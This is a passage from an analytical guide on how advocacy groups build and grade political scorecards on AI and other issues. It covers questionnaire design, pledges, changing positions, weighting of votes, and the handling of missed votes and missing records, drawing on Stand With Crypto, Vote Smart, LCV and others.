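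After the midterms, Newsweek used the scorecard to argue that the members keenest on AI were the most likely to lose. It reported that 13 of the 15 defeated House Republicans were boosters. This figure means little without the share of boosters among House Republicans who won. If that share was also 87%, boosters were no more likely to lose than other House Republicans. Newsweek also wrongly gives two out of five defeated Senate Republicans as 60%. It seems to have included a third, Darlene Graham of South Carolina, who had received a lot of money from the AI industry, but donations are not part of a senator's record. A maker who uses a scorecard to explain an election should at least compare losers with winners from the same party in similarly close races.

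### Describing positions without grading them

*Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes eight possible 2028 presidential candidates without grading them. The article appeared on 1 December in Transformer, a publication about AI policy, and covers the Republicans JD Vance, Marco Rubio and Ron DeSantis and the Democrats Gavin Newsom, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, Jon Ossoff, Kamala Harris and Pete Buttigieg. They have held different offices, including governor, senator and cabinet secretary, so they have no common set of votes to compare.

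The entry on Vance includes his reason for opposing AI rules, which a number would leave out. In a speech in Paris in February 2025, the vice president warned European leaders against burdensome AI rules. In September 2026, when the heads of AI companies asked for government oversight, Vance said their request felt like a "Trojan horse". Stokel-Walker explains that Vance worries about large companies using regulation to shut out smaller competitors. His position would presumably count as a booster's view of regulation on Newsweek's scale. But someone with Vance's reason might accept rules that applied only to the largest companies, which an opponent of all regulation would reject.

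The article links to its evidence, so readers can check the statements. The profiles still depend on which statements the writer chose and how the writer interpreted them, as in phrases like "seems to view". Each entry also has a one-line summary that amounts to a verdict, such as "The AI accelerationist who doesn't trust Silicon Valley" for Vance. Profiles like these suit a presidential primary but would be hard to write and keep current for all of Congress. NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* takes an intermediate approach, sorting 256 members into loose groups such as "positive" and "mixed".

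### Stand With Crypto

The closest precedent in technology policy is Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group founded by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. It grades politicians from A ("strongly supports crypto") to F ("strongly against crypto"), using votes and public statements. Like a group that scores candidates on AI, it has to rate many candidates who have never voted on its issue, and it works alongside an industry that spends heavily on elections.

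During the 2024 campaign, Irwin's *Is Stand With Crypto Being Honest With Voters?* described how Stand With Crypto decided its grades. Irwin, a reporter for the crypto news outlet Unchained, had relied on the group's scorecard until some grades stopped matching what lobbyists and officials were saying. A source inside the group said it used a "general rubric" that ranked votes above statements, formal statements above passing remarks, and policy papers above tweets. The source did not say what a politician had to do to earn a particular letter grade.

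After collecting this evidence, the group considered "community feedback", mostly social media posts addressed to it. Its executive director, Logan Dobson, also considered private conversations with "key stakeholders", who Irwin thinks probably included donors. The source said Dobson alone was "accountable for every score".

The best-known dispute was over Kamala Harris's grade. In late September 2024 the group gave the vice president a B after she made a short statement at a fundraiser about encouraging digital assets while protecting consumers. Many people in the industry thought this was far too generous, and the group replaced the B with "N/A". Dobson explained in a post, later deleted, that the group was making grades harder to get. The group had used the scorecard to "amplify and boost" candidates' statements about crypto, to show that crypto voters were gaining influence.

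Dobson's explanation is a reasonable defence if the grade is meant to encourage candidates. A politician who takes a small step gets a good mark, and others see that friendly statements are rewarded. But voters who read the B as a finding about Harris's policy would have been misled. The investor Scott Johnsson, who criticised the grade, called the group's staff "very candid" but said that appearing to decide grades in "smoke filled rooms" was damaging.

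Irwin also found conflicts of interest. Dobson was a vice president at Targeted Victory, a consulting firm that had received more than $75 million from Republican campaign groups that year. Stand With Crypto denied any affiliation with Fairshake, the industry's main super PAC, although Coinbase had funded both. Stand With Crypto's home page reported more than $206 million in donations to "crypto advocates", of which $204 million had gone to Fairshake. This doesn't prove that Dobson changed a grade for money or party, but outsiders couldn't check whether he had because there was no published rule for turning evidence into grades.

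In 2026 the group still gave letter grades, now based partly on a questionnaire. Its community director, Mason Lynaugh, said the group would use candidates' answers to make sure "every voter is informed". In March it held a reception on Capitol Hill for members of Congress with top grades, according to Stand With Crypto's *News & Press*, and launched a "Crypto Champion" collection of digital tokens in their honour.

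That month it also gave an F to Juliana Stratton, a Democrat running for the Senate in Illinois. Its page on Stratton listed one statement and no votes as the basis for the grade. In the statement, a post on X, she complained that "crypto bros" were putting $7 million into the race to stop her campaign. White, a critic of the crypto industry, objected that Stratton had received the F solely for criticising the industry's spending, which had already reached $5.5 million.

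Stratton's post took no position on how the government should regulate cryptocurrency, though a defender of the grade could say that the phrase "crypto bros" shows hostility. A voter might also have thought the F prompted the spending, when the spending came first. The F rested on one short statement, the same amount of evidence that was not enough for Harris to keep her B. That is hard to reconcile with Dobson's promise in 2024 to require more evidence.

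Crypto super PACs spent more than $170 million on the 2026 midterms, and several of their prominent favourites lost, according to *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026). *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) adds that crypto and AI groups won every race that was already safe, but that most of their money in competitive races went to candidates who lost. These results concern advertising money, so they can't be used to judge whether the grades were accurate.

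An AI group could show the statements and votes behind each grade, which is the best feature of Stand With Crypto's pages. White could criticise the F because the page showed the evidence for it. The group should also set a minimum amount of evidence and apply it equally to friends and opponents. If it required at least two separate items, including one about policy, Stratton would have got no grade, and Harris would not have got one for that single statement. Neither complaints about the AI industry's election spending nor praise for it from a candidate who benefits should count as a position on AI.

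### When politicians change their positions

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, wrote on X that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several current employees publicly agreed. Solender reports that by 11 September dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. A scorecard that closed on 7 September would have missed these calls, and one that closed on 12 September would have recorded positions only a few days old.

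Many of the statements were too vague to score. Johnny Olszewski, a Maryland Democrat, said that Congress should "act with urgency" but did not say how. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar were more specific, promising a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. A scorer could record the promise as a statement, but should give credit for a bill only after the two lawmakers introduce one. Solender also quotes a senior Democrat who said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong". That remark can't count for or against anyone because the lawmaker spoke anonymously.

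Two legislators can sponsor the same bill and still seem to disagree in their posts. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill together that would require developers to build a "kill switch" into AI systems. Lieu later responded to the warnings by promoting the bill, while Moran wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and called for prudent policymaking. From their posts alone, Lieu would seem to want strict rules and Moran to be wary of them.

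To follow changes like these, a scorecard needs to show the date of every item and when the scorer last checked the record. *What Washington Says About AGI*, which used language models to rate politicians, acknowledges that politicians change their minds so often that it is hard to know which views are current. The table shows how a scorer might record four politicians whose statements on AI span several months. The evidence comes from *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals* (Stokel-Walker, Trahan, Axios, and Colvin, 2026).

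| Politician | Earlier | Later | Suggested entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | December 2025: office won't say whether she supports a data centre moratorium | By August 2026: supports a pause on data centres | New position, not a reversal |
| Gavin Newsom | August 2026: does not respond on Sanders's call for a pause | September 2026: signs an order speeding up a state law on independent oversight and kill switches | Supports oversight, no record on a pause |
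| Lori Trahan | Summer 2026: introduces the FRONTIER Act | December 2026: plans a version that lets the government pause models | Mark for the existing bill, with the plan noted |
| JD Vance | February 2025: warns against burdensome rules | September 2026: suspicious of companies' calls for oversight | Same position, with both dates |

The August entries draw on Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026), which found that about half of the possible Democratic candidates did not respond. Newsom did not answer the question about a pause in his September order either, so it would be wrong to count the order as a change of mind.

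In December Trahan described the failed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as a near disaster, six months after publishing a draft with Obernolte that included a three-year freeze. The draft paired its freeze with federal rules, which the moratorium lacked, so a scorer should compare the two proposals before calling this a reversal.

Some groups let old items count for less. One simple method halves an item's weight for every year of its age:

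weight = 0.5^(age in years)

Suppose a senator opposed binding AI standards two years ago, which earns 0 marks, and supports them today, which earns 2. The old statement has a weight of 0.25 and the new one a weight of 1, so the weighted average is (0 × 0.25 + 2 × 1) ÷ 1.25, or 1.6 marks. Without the discount, the average would be 1, and either score would correspond to an intermediate position that the senator has never held.

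If the senator's only item is two years old, discounting by age doesn't lower its influence, because the weight cancels out and the score is the same as for an item from yesterday. Discounting can also favour talk over action, because a post from today would outweigh a two-year-old bill by four to one unless the formula also accounts for the kind of evidence.

A scorecard with only a few items per person is clearer if it shows the latest position as the current one and prints the earlier one beside it, with both dates. The newer act should normally involve at least as much effort or political risk as the one it replaces. For example, a cosponsorship can replace an old speech, but a friendly post shouldn't replace a vote. For long records, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce publishes annual scores and a lifetime average, so readers can see both a member's recent conduct and the whole career.

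The group also has to decide how much to hold a legislator's earlier position against them. If it wants to press legislators, it has good reason to give full credit to those who change their position, since they have less reason to switch if the old mark stays. Voters may care more about whether the new position will last. Even recorded votes can be unreliable evidence when a bill has no chance of becoming law. Roll Call's *Why some Republicans switched votes on bills they previously supported* (2021) found that 20 House Republicans voted against bills they had supported in the previous Congress. Those bills had died in a Republican Senate the first time, but by 2021 Democrats controlled both chambers, so the same votes could have had consequences. The Democrats who called for AI laws in September 2026, when Republican leaders had no plans to pass any, will face a similar test when their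 party takes over Congress in January 2027.

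## Questionnaires and pledges

When a candidate has no record on AI, a group can send a questionnaire. Everyone in a race then gets the same questions, including challengers who have never held office. But stating a position on a form commits a candidate to little, and many candidates never return the form.

### Writing the questions

Closed questions offer fixed answers, such as yes, no and undecided. Candidates can answer them quickly, and two researchers will mark them the same way. Open questions let candidates explain themselves, which is useful when people oppose the same bill for different reasons, but someone has to interpret what they write. A sensible compromise is to mark a closed answer and leave a short space for comments. A board member of Vote Smart, which sends candidates a questionnaire called the Political Courage Test, told the Illinois radio station WTAX that candidates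 could use their own words and did not have to answer everything.

Each question should cover one policy. A candidate who wants audits of AI developers but no new whistleblower law can't give an honest yes or no to a question about both. The question also has to suit the office. A senator can vote on preemption, but a governor can only say whether Congress should pass it.

A question's wording should not give away the answer the group wants. The New York Working Families Party's *2026 NYWFP Federal Questionnaire* introduces the debt ceiling, the legal limit on federal borrowing, as "an arcane law", so candidates can guess what the party thinks of it. This does little harm if the party only wants to find people who agree with it. It would be a bigger problem in a scorecard that presents the answers to voters as the candidates' own views. A charity that asks biased questions also risks its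 tax exemption.

A question on AI shows how wording can spoil the answers. In August 2026 Axios asked nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates whether they supported Bernie Sanders's call for the heads of AI companies to "stop building machines that humans cannot control". Only one answered directly. Axios was quoting Sanders, which is normal in journalism, but the phrase would work badly in a questionnaire. Nobody wants machines that humans cannot control, so a no sounds reckless, while a yes could mean anything from a permanent ban to better testing. A neutral version might read:

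> Should federal law temporarily ban companies from training AI models more capable than those now on the market? (Yes / No / Undecided)
>
> If yes, what would have to happen before the ban ended? If no, what rules, if any, would you support instead?

This version names a policy without giving the reason for it. The follow-up also addresses an objection from Rahm Emanuel, the former mayor of Chicago, who told Axios, "A pause is fine — but then what?" Before sending a questionnaire, the group can show the draft to a supporter and an opponent of each policy and ask both whether they could answer truthfully without embarrassment.

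Neutral wording can't hide the views of a well-known group, and the Center for Humane Technology doesn't try to hide its views in its voter guide. The guide's five questions cover regulation, job losses, companies' accountability for harm, children's use of chatbots, and local communities' say over AI. The introduction to one topic states that AI products "wreck havoc on the public". For each question, the guide describes green, yellow and red replies. Yellow is for candidates who broadly see the problem but may not grasp the solutions. A candidate who has studied AI closely and thinks existing law is sufficient might well be rated red.

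The same organisation's campaign guide, *AI and the 2026 U.S. Midterms*, gives candidates polling figures and advice on how to discuss these subjects. Anyone who has read it can give an answer that scores green without having thought much about AI. A voter at a public meeting can ask a follow-up question, but a group that sends a form has only the written reply. The group can't tell from that reply what the candidate believes, so it should treat the reply as a commitment and check later whether the candidate kept it.

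### Who answers, and by when

Staff often answer for politicians. When Axios asked its questions, a spokesperson for Senator Mark Kelly gave the senator's view on data centres. Chris Murphy's office sent a link to a blog post, and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff pointed to the congresswoman's data centre bill but declined to comment on halting AI. Since a rule against staff replies would be unrealistic, the group can require the candidate, or a named person with authority to speak for the campaign, to confirm the answers are the candidate's own. A link to an old post is not an answer, but a scorer can file it with the candidate's public statements.

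All candidates should get the same deadline and the same number of reminders. If a group phones its friends three times and sends its opponents a single email, its friends will look more open. Vote Smart (2020) contacted every candidate up to 14 times over ten months, by phone, email and letter, which is more than a small group could manage. A group can reasonably accept late answers and print the date beside them, as long as it does this for everyone.

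The covering letter should explain how the group will use the answers. For example, Citizens Union, a New York civic group, tells candidates that their responses are one of several factors in deciding whom it prefers. A scorecard should publish each answer in full beside the exact question, because a mark alone would hide a condition such as "yes, but only for the largest companies".

### Questionnaires from groups that spend on elections

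In February 2026, Public First Action, the advocacy group in the Public First network, announced an AI questionnaire for candidates for the House, the Senate, governor, and state attorney general. According to Axios, the questions covered transparency, children, jobs, national security, whistleblowers, and the balance between federal and state policy. The group said it wanted to make AI a standard campaign topic.

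Public First Action also had ties to three political action committees, one for each party and one for both. When it announced the questionnaire, it was already running ads supporting two of Marsha Blackburn's bills, and the Republican committee was backing Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. According to the Texas Tribune (2026), Anthropic reported giving the group $20 million, and the group does not have to disclose its donors.

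This money gives candidates a good reason to reply, but also a reason to tell the group what it wants to hear. It may deter other candidates from replying, because an answer that pleases one network could provoke the other. In September 2026 the progressive news site Common Dreams quoted a complaint that candidates were avoiding AI "for fear of unleashing attack ads" from super PACs. Anyone who uses such answers in a separate scorecard should tell readers who asked the questions and how much that group was spending.

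Guardrails Action was more confrontational. On 7 October, less than four weeks before the midterms, it and other progressive groups published a letter to candidates warning that politicians would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulations (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). Wimbish describes Guardrails Action as a 501(c)(4) organisation that launched alongside a super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, whose funders include the American Federation of Teachers and the Working Families Party. The threat was credible because the super PAC announced $1.2 million of spending against three candidates on the same day (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*).

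The group may well get commitments by threatening candidates publicly, and it can hold the winners to them later. But the responses are poor evidence for a scorecard. Some candidates will sign to avoid trouble, and others will ignore the letter because they dislike ultimatums, whatever they think about AI. The late date also left voters no time to see whether candidates kept their promises.

### When candidates do not answer

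Vote Smart has sent its test to candidates at every election since 1992, and most of those who run for Congress now ignore it.

| Election year | Candidates who answered |
|---|---|
| 1996 | 72% |
| 2012 | 23% |
| 2014 | 20% |
| 2016 | 24% |
| 2018 | 26% |
| 2020 | 24% |

The figures come from Vote Smart's announcements, including *2014 National PCT Results Released* (2014) and one from 2018. All of the decline that Vote Smart calls dramatic happened before 2012, and the rate has barely changed since.

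Low response rates make it especially hard for voters to compare candidates within a race. If each candidate in a two-person race has a 24% chance of answering and decides independently, both will answer in only about 6% of races (0.24 × 0.24). At the 1996 rate, both would answer in 52%. In practice the decisions are probably linked, because a candidate has less reason to answer if the opponent doesn't.

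The candidates most likely to win also seem the least likely to answer. A Vote Smart official told Public News Service (2007) that the campaigns able to raise the most money were generally the least willing to answer. Hillary Clinton and Barack Obama were among the presidential candidates who had not responded. In 2010, 65% of Nevada's candidates for Congress did not answer, including every incumbent, according to the Nevada Appeal's *Most Nevada candidates pass on issues questionnaire*. In 2018 and 2020, candidates most often told Vote Smart that they didn't answer because opponents might use their answers in attack ads. A leading candidate has more to lose from this than an unknown who needs the publicity. Vote Smart's *Candidates Flunk 20-Year Study of Political Courage* (2012) found that candidates in some states consistently answered less than those in others, so local custom may matter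 too.

When a candidate doesn't answer the questionnaire, a scorecard can leave the score blank, give a failing score, or base the score on the public record. The table applies each rule to the criterion on binding AI standards, which gives 2 marks for supporting standards that a federal body sets and enforces, and 0 for opposing binding standards.

| Candidate | Blank | Failing mark | Public record |
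|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, and supports such standards | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ignores the form, but has cosponsored a bill for such standards | Blank | 0 | 2 |
| Ignores the form, and opposes binding standards on the campaign website | Blank | 0 | 0 |
| Ignores the form, and has never mentioned AI | Blank | 0 | No record |

Leaving a blank for politicians who don't respond avoids false claims, but it lets them hide an unpopular record by ignoring the form. Giving them a failing mark assigns the same 0 to a supporter, an opponent and someone who may have no opinion. Similarly, the Australian Medical Association's report card for the 2025 election gives a party red on a health topic if it has made no commitments or if its commitments conflict with the AMA's policy, so readers can't tell silence from disagreement (AMA 2025).

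Vote Smart's test also fails everyone who refuses, but it measures only willingness to answer. According to Vote Smart's *About the Political Courage Test*, candidates who respond pass whatever they say, so the mark is misleading only if readers take it as a rating of the candidate's policies. The main argument for failing non-responders is that it pushes candidates to reply, but years of failing marks and press releases about cowardice have not raised Vote Smart's response rate much above 20%.

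Candidates have more reason to care about grades from the National Rifle Association (NRA), the largest American gun-rights group, because it has members who vote based on candidates' positions on guns. Its grades run from A+ to F. A newcomer who gives the right answers can get an "AQ", a grade based on the questionnaire alone. A candidate who refuses to answer gets a question mark. The NRA tells readers that a refusal is often a sign of "indifference, if not outright hostility" towards gun owners' rights.

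The separate symbols are worth copying because they distinguish promises from votes, and silence from an F. The NRA's explanation of the question mark is less suitable for AI. Candidates who support gun rights usually gain from telling the NRA so, so their silence is fairly informative. On AI, many candidates have not formed a view, and those who have may be staying quiet to avoid the super PACs.

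Scoring candidates from the public record takes the most work but gives voters the most information. Citizens Count's *2026 Federal Candidate Survey*, in New Hampshire, uses candidates' own answers first and searches newspapers and Facebook for the positions of those who do not reply. Vote Smart took a similar approach and announced in *2016 Congressional Political Courage Test Results* (2016) that it had researched all candidates' positions on thirteen issues. An AI scorecard could do the same and print "did not answer" in a separate column, so that ignoring the questionnaire would not lower a candidate's policy score but voters could still see who had not answered.

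### Question marks for the main Australian parties

Australians for AI Safety, a campaign coordinated by the charity Good Ancestors, faced this problem in the federal election of May 2025. It scored parties and candidates on two proposals: an independent AI Safety Institute to test frontier models, and an AI Act that would place mandatory safeguards and clear liability on companies that develop or use high-risk AI.

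The campaign also enlisted voters to get answers from candidates. *Australians for AI Safety launches new election campaign* describes a scorecard arranged by electorate, with a tool for emailing local candidates who had not stated a position. Candidates may find it harder to ignore a constituent than an advocacy group. Australians for AI Safety later said tens of thousands of Australians had used the scorecard, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts*. The group did not say how many candidates had replied because of the emails.

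Small parties were the first to take clear positions. According to the group's statement in the Journal of Cyber Policy's *The $600 Billion Question* (2025), by 7 April the Animal Justice Party had backed both proposals and the Libertarian Party had rejected the institute as a "government scheme", but Labor and the Liberal–National Coalition had announced no concrete policies. The final scorecard came out on 30 April, three days before the vote. The Journal of Cyber Policy's *Study reveals record-low public trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the Greens and three small parties fully supported both proposals. Labor and the Coalition, the only two with a realistic chance of leading a government, got question marks.

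The Coalition had in fact replied, accusing the Labor government of failing to take decisive action on AI, but it took no clear position on either proposal. A question mark was fair for that answer. In *Dissenting report*, however, two Coalition senators on a parliamentary committee, McGrath and Reynolds, had written that the committee's Coalition members did "not necessarily oppose" an AI Act but saw economy-wide safeguards as a last resort. Two senators can't commit a whole party, but a scorecard could have printed their view beside the question mark.

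Labor won, and its government announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2025 with $30 million over four years, according to Kate Chaney's *Supercharging our AI safety institute now could make all the difference* (2026). By July 2026, according to the minister Andrew Charlton, the institute was in operation and testing frontier models. But Labor's plan contained no legislated guardrails, and a Greens senator called the institute a "toothless tiger", according to Cyber Daily's *Reactions to Labor's national AI plan mixed*. If the scorecard had treated Labor's silence as opposition to both proposals, it would have been wrong about the institute within seven months.

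### Pledges

The group writes the pledge, so it can choose wording that is easy to check later. Candidates can only sign or refuse, while in a questionnaire they can add conditions.

The best-known American example is the Taxpayer Protection Pledge, which the anti-tax group Americans for Tax Reform has promoted since the 1980s. Candidates for Congress promise to oppose increases in income tax rates, and cuts to deductions and credits that aren't matched by lower rates. They sign in front of witnesses, and the promise is to their constituents for as long as they hold the office. No court would enforce it. Signers keep it because the group publishes their names and tells voters when it thinks someone has broken the promise, and a challenger in the next primary can use that accusation against them.

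Even this text can require judgement to apply. On 1 January 2013 Congress voted to keep most of the tax cuts passed under President George W. Bush but to let rates rise for the highest earners. Americans for Tax Reform ruled that Republicans who voted yes had kept the pledge, because all of the cuts had expired at midnight and so the bill lowered taxes from their new level. If Congress had passed the same rates a day earlier, the group could have called it a breach. A group that records breaches has to publish its reasoning, because unexplained rulings will look like favours.

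In survey experiments about taxes, Michael Tomz and Robert Van Houweling's *Political Pledges as Credible Commitments* found that a pledge made voters more confident that a candidate would stick to a position. Voters also punished a politician more for breaking a pledge than for abandoning an ordinary statement. This supports giving a pledge more weight than a passing remark. However, such experiments tell participants about the broken pledge, while real voters have to hear about it from somebody, so a pledge is unlikely to restrain anyone unless the group keeps monitoring candidates after the election.

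ACS CAN, the advocacy arm of the American Cancer Society, asks candidates for federal office to sign a pledge called the Cancer Promise, but doesn't threaten those who decline. Signers agree to support annual increases in research funding, protect and expand access to health care, and support cancer prevention. ACS CAN doesn't endorse candidates or give money to campaigns. Its 2024 list shows a tick for each signer and marks everyone else as "has not yet responded".

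Of the 62 candidates on the list, 31 had signed: 20 of the 31 Democrats and 11 of the 30 Republicans. Both main Senate candidates in Maryland signed, so the promise could not help voters choose between them, but it did commit whoever won. In one New Jersey district the Republican challenger signed and the Democratic incumbent, Frank Pallone, did not. Pallone was the senior Democrat on the House committee that handles much of health policy, and it would be unreasonable to conclude that he opposed cancer research. ACS CAN's neutral note does not imply this, but it also puts little pressure on candidates to sign.

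More than 15 candidates in the 2026 midterms signed the AI Pact, a set of five promises from an offshoot of a group that campaigns against money in politics. All the signers were Democrats except Dan Osborn, an independent running for the Senate in Nebraska. The promises include advocating mandatory safety reviews for AI models and supporting policies against excessive energy use by data centres. The organisers wanted a minimum that many candidates could accept, and deliberately did not ask for a moratorium on data centres.

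Such promises are hard to break. A signer who gives one speech in favour of safety reviews has arguably kept the first, and nobody has defined "excessive" for the second. The pledge in the *2026 Florida Legislative Candidate Questionnaire* to "restore liberty, not restrict it" is even vaguer. Some pledges are specific. Nover, in *'I pledge allegiance against AI'*, describes one in which a newspaper columnist asked the 2024 presidential candidates to label campaign material made with AI and not to use AI to misrepresent their opponents. A scorecard on AI policy should give no marks for signing this pledge, because it covers how candidates campaign, not which policies they support.

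A more checkable promise for a House candidate in 2026 would be: "Until January 2029, I will vote against any bill that overrides state AI safety laws, unless it sets federal rules at least as strict." It covers votes, which the House clerk records, and includes a specific exception. It also ends with the two-year term, because a promise that seems wise now may be a bad one after several more generations of AI models. The group would still have to publish how it compares the strictness of federal and state rules.

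Candidates who refuse to sign a pledge should get no mark for the refusal itself. Some refuse all pledges on principle, and others may support the aim but want room to negotiate. If they explain the refusal publicly, the scorer can mark the explanation like any other statement.

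## Turning the evidence into a score or grade

After marking every vote, bill, statement and questionnaire answer, a group has to combine the marks into a score or grade. Two groups that agree on every mark can still publish different grades, because there is no single right way to combine them.

### Weights

For more than 40 years the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby, scored members of Congress only on their votes. In 2019 it reduced votes to 80% of the score. Another 10% is now for "leadership", which members earn by cosponsoring bills the Chamber endorses and not cosponsoring bills it opposes. The last 10% is for bipartisanship, which the Chamber measures by how often a member cosponsors the other party's bills on any subject, excluding bills the Chamber opposes.

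The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2019) explained that ordinary members often cannot control whether a bill comes to a vote, so a score based only on votes ignored their support for bills that leaders never scheduled. It also wanted to reward compromise. Roll Call's *In major shift, Chamber of Commerce to rate lawmakers on bipartisanship* (2019) links this aim to business frustration with repeated crises in Congress, including a government shutdown then in its fourth week. Howard (2019), a senior vice president of the Chamber, wrote in a letter to Congress that the credit for cosponsoring was also meant to "build momentum" for the Chamber's positions.

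The argument about unscheduled bills applies strongly to AI, because leaders have scheduled so few votes on it. The bipartisanship mark is a worse model for an AI scorecard, because members can earn it with bills on unrelated subjects such as highways or veterans. Chamber sources told Roll Call that Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, was instrumental in designing the new system. Gottheimer co-chaired a bipartisan caucus, had the Chamber's endorsement in 2018, and had asked it to give more credit for working across the aisle. A group that takes advice from politicians it rates should at least disclose it.

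Groups can also weight individual votes. Club for Growth gives more points to more important votes. If the year's votes add up to 100 points, a member who gets only a 20-point tax vote wrong scores 80, while one who gets only a 2-point vote wrong scores 98. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce may count a vote twice, but only if it has told Congress beforehand. This prevents it from choosing the weights after it knows how members voted.

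The Council for Innovation Promotion (C4IP), a coalition that campaigns for strong patents and copyrights, had a problem much like that of an AI group. For the first edition of C4IP's *The Congressional Innovation Scorecard* (2024), it found only eleven votes on intellectual property in three Congresses, and six of those were voice votes or unanimous consent agreements. It therefore scored members on three dimensions:

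- **Votes:** 1 point for the most important bills, 0.75 for the middle group and 0.5 for the least important.
- **Bills:** the same points for cosponsoring a bill, and double for sponsoring it.
- **Leadership and advocacy:** 1 point for a major speech or an official letter to a federal agency, and 0.5 for smaller efforts.

C4IP subtracts the same number of points for acts it disapproves of, so a total can fall below zero. Acts in recent Congresses count for more, but C4IP's explanation of the method doesn't give the weights, so readers can't recalculate a score. A detailed speech to a national audience earns as many points as a vote on the most important bill.

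AJP Action, the Palestinian rights group, used different weights for each chamber in 2024:

| Evidence | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | 60% | 30% |
| Letters circulated among members | 30% | 20% |
| Statements | 5% | 40% |
| Bills | 5% | 10% |

The group reasoned that senators had fewer relevant votes and that their influence comes more from their statements and their relationship with the administration. This is defensible, but it makes the score depend heavily on the evidence that is easiest for a politician to produce. The percentages also don't show how much each item counts. AJP Action found one Senate bill to score, so that bill made up 10% of a senator's score. It found two House bills, and each made up 2.5% of a representative's score. If an AI group gave votes 40% of the score and had only two votes to count, each vote would make up 20%.

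AJP Action replaced percentages with point totals in its 2026 scorecard. Members get 3 points for sponsoring or cosponsoring a bill, 2 for a vote and 1 for a letter, and lose the same number for actions that support the opposing side. The group now calls sponsorship the strongest action a member can take, but cosponsoring a bill takes so little effort that it is hard to see why it should count for more than a vote.

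### Missed votes

Suppose a group scores ten votes, and a member agrees with it on six, disagrees on two and misses two. The score depends on how the group treats the missed votes:

| Missed votes | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 6 ÷ 8 | 75 |
| Count as half right | 7 ÷ 10 | 70 |
| Count as wrong | 6 ÷ 10 | 60 |

Club for Growth leaves absences out, though it reserves the right to count one if the member's position was clear anyway. LCV counts them as wrong unless the member had an accepted excuse. Half credit is the default in the scorecard software that Rogers (2022) describes for the bill-tracking company BillTrack50. The software adds a point for a right vote, subtracts one for a wrong vote and gives nothing for a missed vote, then converts the total to a scale from 0 to 100:

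score = 100 × (total + possible total) ÷ (2 × possible total)

The member in the example totals 6 − 2 = 4 out of a possible 10, which gives 100 × 14 ÷ 20 = 70. AJP Action's 2026 points have a similar effect. The group says missed votes do not enter a member's score, but a missed vote earns 0 points, halfway between the 2 for a right vote and the −2 for a wrong one. Missing votes therefore makes it harder to reach the fixed total needed for an A.

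Scores under LCV's rule can mislead readers about a politician's views. Bernie Sanders, Elizabeth Warren and Amy Klobuchar all scored 100 for 2018. For 2019, when all three were running for president, Sanders scored 69 and the other two 79, according to The Hill's *Both parties see gains on environmental scorecard* (2020). LCV's vice president attributed Sanders's score to missed votes and called him a "lifelong environmental champion".

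The League of Conservation Voters (LCV) gave Republican senator John McCain a zero for 2007, and the liberal group MoveOn.org publicised the score during his presidential campaign. Holan (2008), in *Absences wrecked his rating*, found that McCain had missed all 15 of the scored votes, whereas most of the other senators with a zero had voted against LCV's position every time. McCain's average score over the previous six years was 44.

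There is a case for counting absences as wrong, because voting is part of the job and a member can stay away to avoid an awkward choice. If the member in the example would have voted wrong on both missed votes, skipping them raised the score from 60 to 75. But a scorer usually can't tell a tactical absence from a campaign trip or a delayed flight, so it seems better to leave missed votes out, print their number beside the score, and give no score to anyone who missed most of them. Club for Growth prints "n.a." when a member was present for too few votes. BillTrack50's software can also leave absences out, but it then shows a 0 for a legislator who missed every vote, which repeats the problem with McCain's score.

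The software can also treat absent legislators as having partly supported the winning outcome. If a bill that the group opposes with a weight of 4 points passes, an absent legislator might lose 1 point. This makes some sense when one vote could have changed the result, but little when the margin was 50 votes.

A group that excuses some absences may be tempted to favor its allies when deciding which legislators qualify. Maine Conservation Voters, a state environmental group, avoids this by leaving the decision to the clerk of the state House and the secretary of the state Senate.

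The treatment of absences can matter more than the weights. Suppose the member in the example has a leadership mark of 80 and a bipartisanship mark of 60. Under the Chamber's weights, with absences left out, the total is

0.8 × 75 + 0.1 × 80 + 0.1 × 60 = 74

If absences count as wrong, the total drops by 12 points to 62. That drop is larger than the most the bipartisanship mark can add, which is 10 points.

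### Gaps in the evidence

On AI, whole records are missing. NOTUS found enough material to place fewer than half of the members of Congress. If a scorecard filled the gaps with a standard number, it would give most members the same score.

Bridge Grades, a project that rates members of Congress on how well they work across party lines, has published its code for handling missing data. The code enters 0 for a missing count and the average for a missing percentage. Zero is reasonable for a count of bills, since a member with no bills on file has probably written none. The programmers still checked which members were missing. They found it natural that House Speaker Mike Johnson had sponsored no bills with support from the other party, but noted that Cleo Fields, a Louisiana Democrat, was "worth double checking". Filling in the average is riskier, because a scorecard on AI that did so would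 assign the typical view of Congress to a senator who had never mentioned the subject.

Scores that add up points have the same problem without anyone choosing a number, because a member who does nothing gets 0. Under C4IP's rules, a member who sponsors one important bill that C4IP likes (+2) and cosponsors two that it dislikes (−2) also gets 0. The first edition gave close to seven in ten members a C or C−, and C4IP described them as showing at best a passing interest in the subject. Voters used to school grades would probably mistake an almost empty record for a mediocre one.

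A scale with zero in the middle can cause the same confusion. *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* (2026), by the consultancy Penta Group, scored 161 primary candidates on AI from −100 to +100. A 0 on such a scale could mean balanced views or no stated views, unless the scorer marks silence separately. The safest course is to print "no record" instead of a number for silent candidates, as for unanswered questionnaires.

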